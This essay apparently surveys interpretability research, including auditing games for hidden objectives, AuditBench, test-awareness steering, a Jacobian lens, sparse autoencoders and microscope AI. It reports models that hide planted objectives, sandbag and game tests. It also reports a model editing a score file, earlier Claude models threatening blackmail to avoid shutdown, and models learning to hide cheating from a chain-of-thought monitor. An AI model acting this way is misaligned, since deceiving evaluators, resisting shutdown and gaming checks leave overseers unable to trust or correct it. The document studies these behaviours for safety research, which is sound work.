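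Language models also gave researchers their first good look at planning. According to *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it picks the rhyming word before it starts the line. Researchers could see the planned word in the model's activations, and when they swapped it for another, the whole line changed. An image classifier could not have provided such an example. The plan covers only a line of verse, though, while the plans that worry alignment researchers might extend over days of work.

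In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques work poorly on today's important behaviours, which tend to involve large models working in complicated environments and writing out long chains of reasoning. When a model runs a program and uses the result to choose its next step, no single pass through the network contains the explanation of its behaviour. The critics were wrong to expect that language or size would stop the research altogether, but their objection still applies to models that act over many steps.

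### Four teams and a hidden objective

The auditing game was meant to test whether interpretability could find a deliberately planted flaw. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published a version for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Such a model gives answers that are likely to score well, even if they are worse for the user. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified it.

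Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. The Clarity team's rules had allowed only interpretability, but the auditors in this game could also use behavioural methods, such as making the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it might reveal things it had learned to hide when answering as an assistant.

Searching the training data was also an easier way to audit the model. In a forum discussion, Marks acknowledged that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, had proved a good alternative to sparse autoencoders in the auditing game. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he and others had realised, so interpretability as a whole was less necessary for the task.

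This makes it impossible to credit interpretability with any definite share of the three successes. It helped some teams, but the experiment does not show that they needed it. The result is still encouraging, because auditors found a concealed objective without knowing what to look for. Searching the data might work less well on a model that nobody had tampered with, because if an objective emerged from millions of ordinary examples, there might be no document that described it.

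Human auditors can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Results from a single model are also hard to generalise. In another game from 2025, some models deliberately performed worse than they could, and auditors who could only talk to the models couldn't tell which ones were doing so.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game as often as they liked. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to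 train the model not to confess, which made

14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

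| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuations of many plain texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many answers whose opening words were supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each of the three best tools used another AI system to generate a wide range of prompts and return the results to the investigator, and none looked inside the model. When the investigator had to use the same techniques without this help, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

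Tools that examined or changed activations helped on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing it. On these models, such tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on any type of model, although they occasionally helped a lot. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The investigator noticed this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which had shown it features related to regulation and criticism of government. With two of the behavioural tools, it noticed this in 15 runs.

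The tools often found relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time following these up.

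A more capable investigator might make better use of the internal evidence. But Sheshadri and colleagues noted that narrow training of this kind may leave unusually clear traces in the models' activations, which should have made them easier to interpret. The benchmark does favour behavioural tools in one respect, because the researchers had confirmed that every model displayed its behaviour in suitable conversations. Interpretability would be most valuable for a model that behaves well whenever someone is watching, and none of the benchmark's 56 models was meant to do that.

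### Models that recognise a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to that case. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's account, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then tried to suppress the recognition with a steering vector. They took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model worked:

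v = activations on one prompt − activations on the other

new activations = old activations − k × v

where k sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

This is the best evidence so far that access to a model's internals can improve an audit. It would have been hard to get the same result by writing better tests, because the model was already good at recognizing tests. But the team understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, and the method didn't require features, circuits or a sparse autoencoder. A steering vector can also have side effects, so a model may behave badly because it no longer suspects a test or because the vector has disturbed something else. Google DeepMind's team called distinguishing the two a core difficulty.

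The problem persisted in the next models. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's capabilities and safety, that the model can often distinguish tests from real use "even when this awareness is not verbalized". The blogger thezvi, who quotes this in *Claude Opus 4.6*, predicted that future versions would recognise tests more often and mention it less. That would make it increasingly unsafe to rely on what a model writes about its own reasoning.

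In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for reading such unspoken thoughts. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation is

word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of numbers for one token in a middle layer. J estimates how changes in h would affect the final layer's lists for this token and later ones, averaged over a thousand sample texts. W converts the result into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words roughly describe the information in h.

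To check whether these words played a part in the model's reasoning, the researchers changed them. They asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the calculation, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

The researchers then used the lens on a scenario in which an AI email assistant discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models had sometimes threatened to blackmail the executive, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When they turned off these and related patterns, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made the threat. This agrees with the steering result, though both results concern the same model and come from the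 same company.

In one case from the real audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. As it typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". The edit was already visible in the transcript, but the lens helped establish that it was not an innocent mistake. This example fits Charbel-Raphaël's complaint that interpretability usually explains what other methods have already found. Even so, developers need to know whether a model cheated knowingly, because a misunderstanding would need a different remedy.

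The lens did better with a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to write subtly sabotaged code. As the model began to answer ordinary programming requests, the lens showed the words "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even where the output looked unremarkable. Nothing similar appeared for an unmodified model. However, the researchers already knew what they had trained the model to do. An auditor who didn't know would have to pick out these words from the many others that appear in the lens.

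Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens only an approximate view of the model's internal workspace. In its basic form, it can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output in roughly the first third of the network is mostly noise. It also misses most of what the model does. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the patterns the lens reads, Claude identified a Spanish passage as French but went on writing fluent Spanish. A well-practised skill can evidently run without those patterns, so the lens might also miss deception if it became as practised as Spanish grammar.

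Interpretability is now a regular part of how Anthropic audits its models, as Olah had hoped. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, as it acted, that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic also measured how often the model recognised that it was being tested, and found that it did not always say so. People outside the company can't check these findings on the same models, although Anthropic has released code that lets them try the lens on open ones.

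### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

While Anthropic was expanding this work, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was losing confidence in its main tool, sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 studying. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that they had tried using sparse autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

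The simplest competitor was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations that researchers train on labelled examples:

harm score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe can use all the activations at once, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features from a sparse autoencoder to avoid this and do better on unfamiliar requests. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 examples from Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 others. The test examples included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get round a model's refusals, and harmless requests that looked dangerous.

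The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single feature could not even fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar new requests, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and these did worse on unfamiliar requests than probes trained on the original activations. The reconstruction had apparently lost information about harmful intent. Goh's 2019 standard was that a readable version of a network should be able to replace the original without loss of accuracy, and the reconstruction did not meet it. The loss is particularly serious for auditors, because harmful intent is the sort of thing they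 look for.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, such as closing brackets, which a probe could have used to tell them apart without detecting harm. The researchers removed these differences before comparing the methods, so the autoencoders may have contributed to the success of the ordinary probes, which outperformed them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues obtained similar results with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), both for finding accidental patterns and for detecting poor data.

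A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features were real in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so they created artificial data from features they had chosen. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of these features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations in ways that matter, but the result makes it unwise to treat a list of 30 million features as an inventory of the concepts a model represents.

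Marks thought the DeepMind team had drawn too strong a conclusion about sparse autoencoders from the probes. He argued that even if an autoencoder split the activations perfectly into meaningful features, a probe that used only a few of them might not do better on unfamiliar requests. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case a method that combines everything has an advantage. Smith and colleagues had also considered this explanation, but replied that the probes were only one reason they had changed their minds. Several other practical applications had failed, the features had many faults, and good uses should have been easier to find if the tool was as powerful as people had hoped.

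The discussion also revealed a disagreement about what interpretability is for. Some researchers value it mainly for discovering problems that nobody has thought of. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to such discoveries. He thought most of the value lay in distinguishing two mechanisms that behave the same way on all the available data. For example, a model might answer questions by reporting what it believes, or by reporting what it thinks people believe. Both mechanisms give the right answer whenever people know it, so training on examples that people have checked can't favour the honest one. Developers might be able to use an interpretability tool to find the two mechanisms and remove one.

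Marks and his colleagues had tried something similar with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed its gender features without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, which Marks accepted as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought. One participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into creating suitable data. That seems right for professions and gender, but it is less convincing for questions no human can answer, because nobody can label the data.

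### The dispute of 2025

In April 2025, a month after the DeepMind team reported its results, Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers could scan a model, train it further to correct the problems, and scan it again. He thought interpretability would very likely reach this point within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

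He worried that powerful AI might come first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. He therefore asked other companies and academics to work on interpretability, and governments to require companies to disclose how they used it. He also argued that restricting chip exports to China could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of that time to make interpretability work. evhub's post similarly suggests that a developer with a strong lead might use it to work with microscopes.

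The following month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued for the opposite course in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They wanted fewer resources to go into reverse-engineering neural networks, and wanted people to plan as though it would not work. They compared a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. Countless weak interactions produce a model's behaviour, so a short list of parts may not be able to explain it.

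They also thought that researchers were asking for too much compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, so

1 terabyte ÷ 1 kilobyte = 1 billion

They argued that if such an explanation could capture the model's behaviour, it should have been possible to build a vastly smaller model in the first place. A summary of only the main patterns will omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

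Hendrycks and Hiscott supported this with a list of past disappointments. Feature visualizations were often strange and hard to connect with a human concept. In 2018 researchers found that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed when layers of the network were replaced with random values. In 2021 others found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences. DeepMind researchers took months to find the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task, and even these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cited DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders, and judged the returns from the field "roughly nonexistent".

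The argument about compression is strong against anyone who hopes to summarise a whole model in a paragraph, but Olah never hoped for that. According to evhub, he was prepared for the readable version to be as long as the Linux kernel. An auditor also rarely needs an explanation of the whole model. For example, researchers could learn something about whether Sonnet 4.5 suspects that it is being tested while leaving nearly everything else unexplained. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because an explanation that covers 99% of a model's behaviour could miss the one circumstance in which the model is dangerous.

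Hendrycks and Hiscott's history is one-sided. It leaves out the curve detectors, the best-tested result in the field, and the game with the hidden objective, which Amodei's essay had described. But their main complaint, that new methods repeatedly looked better at first than after comparison with simpler ones, fits sparse autoencoders well.

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that a model's reasoning follows any process people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They require such an explanation to be causal and falsifiable, so that an experiment could show it to be wrong. Replacing "spider" with "ant" is one such experiment. It supports their view for one step of one calculation, but neither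 side has shown how much of a large model would pass such tests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommended representation engineering, a field Hendrycks had helped to establish. Its practitioners look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them without working out the underlying circuits. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 used a similar method. It also counts as interpretability in the broad sense, since it depends on a model's internal workings, so the two camps differ less in practice than their essays suggest.

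By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had moved to a similar position. Disappointed by the progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including its own, it had dropped that goal. It recommended starting from a safety problem, choosing a task on current models that would show whether researchers were making progress, and trying the simplest methods first. The team thought this approach would have saved it time with sparse autoencoders. For months it had measured how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful.

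The team continued to study model internals. It credited the field with unexpected discoveries, such as how models plan ahead and how they represent whether they know about a person or place. It also called the more ambitious research one bet among several and said it couldn't rule out success. Amodei's 2027 deadline has not yet passed, but on AuditBench the best tool of any kind found only 58% of the planted behaviours with ten guesses each, which is far from a reliable scan.

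### Training against what the tools can see

In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warned that a model trained to look right when viewed through an interpretability tool might learn to fool the tool. The clearest later evidence comes from chains of thought, the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Chains of thought are text rather than activations, but developers also read them to find out how a model reached its answer.

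In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to monitor the reasoning of a model that was learning to solve programming problems. The monitor was good at detecting when the model planned to cheat. When the researchers also penalised the model for planning to cheat in its reasoning, it cheated less at first, but with enough training it went on cheating and stopped writing about it.

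OpenAI said in September 2026 that the automated graders in its reinforcement learning do not have access to the chain of thought. Without that access, a grader can't directly reward a model for writing innocent-looking reasoning, so the reasoning should remain more useful to a human or automated monitor. This protection is incomplete because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, and training it to make its answers look good may also change how it writes its reasoning.

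AuditBench provides some evidence that training a model not to confess may also make its internals less useful to an auditor. Its models were trained not to confess by one of two methods. The weaker method only showed them good examples of not confessing, while the stronger one also used their confessions as examples of what to avoid. Neither method penalised anything inside the network. Tools that read or changed activations still helped the investigator with the weakly trained models that had learned from documents, but with the strongly trained ones its success rate was 3.5 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues did not establish why, and the investigator might have been worse at following up weaker clues.

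Gurnee and colleagues found that training can also change internal reasoning for the better. They reasoned that if a model thinks with words it might say, teaching it what to say could change how it thinks. They trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained this directly. After the training, the lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honest" while the model worked. When the researchers removed the patterns for these words, most of the improvement disappeared, which is good evidence that the patterns affected what the model did.

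This is close to what Olah and his colleagues had wanted from feedback on a model's reasoning, and it avoids rewarding the model directly for how its activations look. But it complicates later audits. Before such training, an auditor who sees the word "honest" in the lens learns something about how the model is approaching a task. Afterwards, the word may only show that the training took hold. To find out whether the pattern still had any effect, the auditor would have to remove it and watch the model's behaviour, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

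## Whether knowledge can be read out of models, and whether that could replace agents

Olah had hoped that the tools for auditing models would also make microscope AI possible. The plan fails if the models' internals contain nothing people can learn. It also fails as a substitute for agents if people learn something but still get far less done than an agent would.

### Filan's test

When Daniel Filan reviewed evhub's post, he found microscope AI intriguing but less convincing than Olah's other three reasons. He suggested using the game of Go as a test case. Free programs stronger than AlphaGo had been available for a couple of years and had changed how people thought about the game. After seeing which corner sequences the programs chose, players revised their views of which side those sequences favoured. They also used the programs' recommended moves and estimates of who was winning to review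 their own games.

All of this came from the programs' outputs. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the internals, although some researchers had tried to visualize them. He didn't know of anyone checking whether the programs understood the late endgame, the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out satisfactorily. That would be a convenient place to start, because researchers would know what to look for. Filan could not tell whether the method had failed or people had hardly tried it.

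The test is fair because it compares the microscope with watching what a strong program does, which is a much easier way to learn from it. A finding passes if it is new to people, holds up when someone else checks it, and could not have been learned just as easily from the program's outputs.

### Human concepts in a chess program

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without data from human games, so any human concept inside it came from self-play. This makes it a better subject for the test than InceptionV1, which learned from photographs that people had labelled.

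McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts with linear probes. They took 100,000 positions from a database of human games and calculated the value of a known concept in each, such as whether the player to move still had both bishops. They trained a probe to predict that value from the network's activations. They repeated this for more than 100 concepts, in every layer and at many stages of training, to see where and when each concept appeared.

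Many of the concepts could be read out of AlphaZero's network, often after about 32,000 of the million training steps and usually by halfway through the network. The researchers also worked out how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, and the values ended up close to those beginners learn.

The study's probes found only concepts that chess players already knew, because a probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined. The study is still encouraging for microscope AI. If a network that has never seen a human game develops concepts that people recognise, it may also have developed some that people don't yet have but could learn.

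The later layers were harder to understand. The researchers also used an automatic method that looks for recurring patterns without any predefined concepts, and most of the patterns it found in these layers remained unexplained. The network's representation of threats first came to resemble the one in a conventional chess program, then diverged from it as AlphaZero grew stronger. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result for a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%.

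Lomasov and colleagues described this as a drift towards "alien representations", which is roughly what Olah had predicted for models that surpass people. But a network might also discard a concept after using it to choose a move, in which case low accuracy in the last few layers would not be evidence of alien ideas.

The McGrath study did produce one small piece of evidence about chess itself. Many players consider two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, equally good. When the researchers trained AlphaZero four times, two of the resulting networks put about 90% of their probability on one reply, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. McGrath and colleagues thought this supported the view that neither reply is clearly better. This evidence came from comparing the networks' preferred moves, so it supports the easier method of studying a model's outputs.

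Outsiders cannot easily check the work on AlphaZero's internals. McGrath and colleagues wrote that sharing its weights was technically infeasible, although other researchers could run similar probes on open chess programs. They ended by asking whether people could go beyond finding human knowledge in the network and learn something new from it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Lisa Schut and five of the same researchers took up that question in a 2023 preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. They pointed out that a machine may be better than people because it has more computing power, because it reasons differently about things people already know, or because it knows things people don't. People can't learn computing power from a machine, so the researchers looked for the other two.

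The final version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the most complete attempt so far to use a network as a microscope. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another, and represented it as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They searched for concepts in six steps:

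1. Find positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move.
2. For each position, record the network's activations along the line of play that AlphaZero chose and along lines it considered and rejected.
3. Find a direction that separates the chosen line from the rejected ones.
4. Keep the direction only if it helps to teach a weaker version of AlphaZero.
5. Keep it only if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games.
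6. Look for other positions that fit the same direction, and use them as puzzles.

The two versions in the first step were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Positions where they disagree probably involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

For the third step, let a₁, a₂ and so on be the activations in one layer. The researchers look for weights v such that

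v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … on the chosen line ≥ v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … on the rejected line

at every move, and they prefer weights that are mostly zero. Suppose that the layer has only two neurons, with activations of 5 and 1 on the chosen line and 3 and 4 on a rejected one. AlphaZero might have wanted more of whatever the first neuron detects, or less of whatever the second detects. If another rejected line has activations of 4 and 0, the second explanation fails, because that line had even less of it. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each chosen line with several rejected ones.

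This produced many candidates, and the fourth step removed 97.6% of them. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The student learned a concept much faster from positions that illustrated it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

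But the students that studied a concept also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. The selected positions may therefore be better training material in general, and some of the benefit may have little to do with the particular concept.

The fifth step is meant to ensure that a concept is new to people. The researchers took a large sample of positions from grandmasters' games and another from AlphaZero's, and ran both through the network. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main patterns of activation in each sample:

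novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of patterns they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would survive the fourth step and about 17 would also survive the fifth.

This filter measures what grandmasters have played, as AlphaZero's network represents it, so an idea that every grandmaster knows but rarely gets to use could pass as new. The researchers acknowledged that the novelty of a chess idea is partly subjective, since almost any idea resembles some older one.

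They then taught 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the players saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

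| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. They did better on eight of the concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If the lessons had made no difference, and each change was equally likely to be up or down, at least eight of the ten changes would have been improvements about 5% of the time.

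Schut and colleagues reported a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the table, which shows 11 more correct answers over 13 concepts, but the standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts and fell for two, and whole-puzzle changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 have a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement is probably more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

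It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues described no comparison group, such as players who studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions. The four grandmasters may simply have got used to AlphaZero's style, or realised that the obvious move was usually wrong. The researchers recognised this possibility but thought it less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious moves. They called the experiment a proof of concept.

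In one of their examples, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance lets White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

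Provoking a weakness is an old idea, and so is sacrificing a queen, but the combination surprised the players. They described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural", which is reasonable evidence of novelty because they were grandmasters. However, the researchers could not fully explain what the puzzles for a concept had in common, and warned that their descriptions might not capture it. Carter and Nielsen had the same difficulty in 2017 with their font tool, because its rule for bold letters remained implicit in the model. A grandmaster may learn an idea from examples even if nobody can write it down, but this limits how far the idea can spread.

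No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the study tested each concept on only one person.

The hardest part of Filan's test to judge is whether the experiment needed AlphaZero's internals. The researchers used activations to find the concepts and group the puzzles, but the players saw only positions and moves, as Go players do when they study with a program. A coach could have chosen puzzles from outputs alone, by collecting positions where AlphaZero's move differs from the one most grandmasters would play. To show that the internals helped, the researchers would have to compare players taught with their puzzles to players taught with the coach's.

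Hubinger's procedure also starts with a model that only predicts, whereas AlphaZero is a reinforcement-learning agent that searches for winning moves. Its search is harmless because AlphaZero can only play board games. The experiment supports the claim that people can learn from a network's internals, but it provides no evidence about whether a powerful predictor would be safe.

### Models of DNA

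Microscope AI might reveal much more in biology than people would notice for themselves, because nobody can read a genome the way chess players recognise a good idea on the board.

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest biological models. The team, which included researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied sparse autoencoders to Evo 2. Many of the features they reported matched things biologists already mark on genomes, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that don't. Existing genome maps therefore provide an independent check that these features are real. But the features are not discoveries, because biologists already knew about them, just as chess players already knew about the bishop pair found in AlphaZero.

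Goodfire claims to have gone further with Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of data on human DNA and the chemical tags attached to it. Prima Mente had built a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in a blood sample. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the researchers expected the classifier to rely on the tags because earlier research had linked changes in them to the disease.

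Probes showed that Pleiades represented both the tags and the length of each fragment. To find out which of these the classifier used, the researchers applied a sparse autoencoder and calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

They then tested whether length was useful without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which made

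7 × 354 = 2,478

candidate measurements. They kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data, and combined them in a simple weighted formula. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and the test data from 25 people in a separate group.

Goodfire measured success by the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing would give 0.5.

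| Measurements used | Score on the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Chemical tags | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The formula that combined all three did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't just detect any brain disease.

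Of the extraction experiments, this is the closest to microscope AI as Olah described it. People trained a model on data, looked inside it, put what they found into words, and used that to build something that didn't need the model. The finding also seems to be new. Goodfire reports that nobody had systematically applied fragment length to Alzheimer's, although researchers already used it to look for cancer.

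This is far from established. With 25 people in the test group, the confidence intervals are so wide that length might be only slightly better than guessing, and they overlap with those for the older measurements. Goodfire also warns that interpretability can show what a model relies on, but not whether this reflects the disease or how the data were collected. For example, if the patients' blood had sat in the laboratory longer than the healthy volunteers' blood, that delay alone might explain a difference in fragment length. The separate test group reduces this risk but cannot exclude it.

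As far as is publicly known, no one independent has confirmed the result either. Goodfire has said that tests on larger groups are under way. Its website presents Prima Mente as a customer, so both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). That is a marketing claim, and a result from 25 people is too preliminary to support it. The same page advertises predictions of which of 4.2 million genetic variants cause disease. Those may be useful to doctors, but they are outputs with explanations attached, like Google Translate's translations, rather than knowledge read out of the model.

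The researchers could have reached the Alzheimer's result without looking inside Pleiades if they had thought to examine fragment length. They could have altered the lengths of the fragments they fed it and watched whether the diagnosis changed, or tested length directly, as cancer researchers had. Goodfire describes interpretability as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first, which is easier to defend than a claim of discovery. Even so, the nine features made sense only because somebody compared them with fragment length, which biologists already knew how to measure. If the classifier had relied on a property nobody had named, the researchers would have been left with unexplained patterns, like those in AlphaZero's later layers.

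### What agents and checked answers have achieved

Even a reliable microscope AI would have to compete with other ways of using AI. Olah expected agents to be more competitive by default, and by 2026 they had become the AI companies' main commercial product. The chess experiment gives some idea of the gap between learning from a model and using it directly, since four of the best players in the world still missed 27 of AlphaZero's 51 moves after their lessons. Studying AlphaZero may help people understand chess better, but letting it play is a better way to win, and most AI customers want results more than understanding.

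People can also ask a model for an answer, check it, and use it only if it is correct, an alternative to microscopes that received less attention in 2019. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A mathematician who trusts Lean, and has checked that the formal statement means what it should, doesn't need to trust the model or know anything about its internals. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

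A written proof is also an explanation that people can study, so they can now learn some of what a model knows from its outputs. AlphaZero and Pleiades cannot produce explanations in words, which is partly why researchers had to look inside them. Asking a language model for an explanation is easier. Studying internals matters most when a model can't express its knowledge in words, or when people have reason to doubt its answers.

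Mathematics is unusually favourable to this approach because a proof is much cheaper to check than to find. Elsewhere, the cost of checking may be the main expense:

cost per confirmed result = cost of one check ÷ chance that an idea is right

Suppose it costs $1 million to test a possible drug and one in 20 works. Each success then costs $20 million. If looking inside a biological model raised the chance to one in ten, it would save $10 million per success. If each test cost only $10, the same improvement would save $100 per success, too little to justify paying a team of interpretability researchers. This favours microscopes in medicine, where any suggestion needs expensive trials, whatever its source. But they have to improve the choice of what to test more than asking the model directly would, and the Alzheimer's study did not compare the two.

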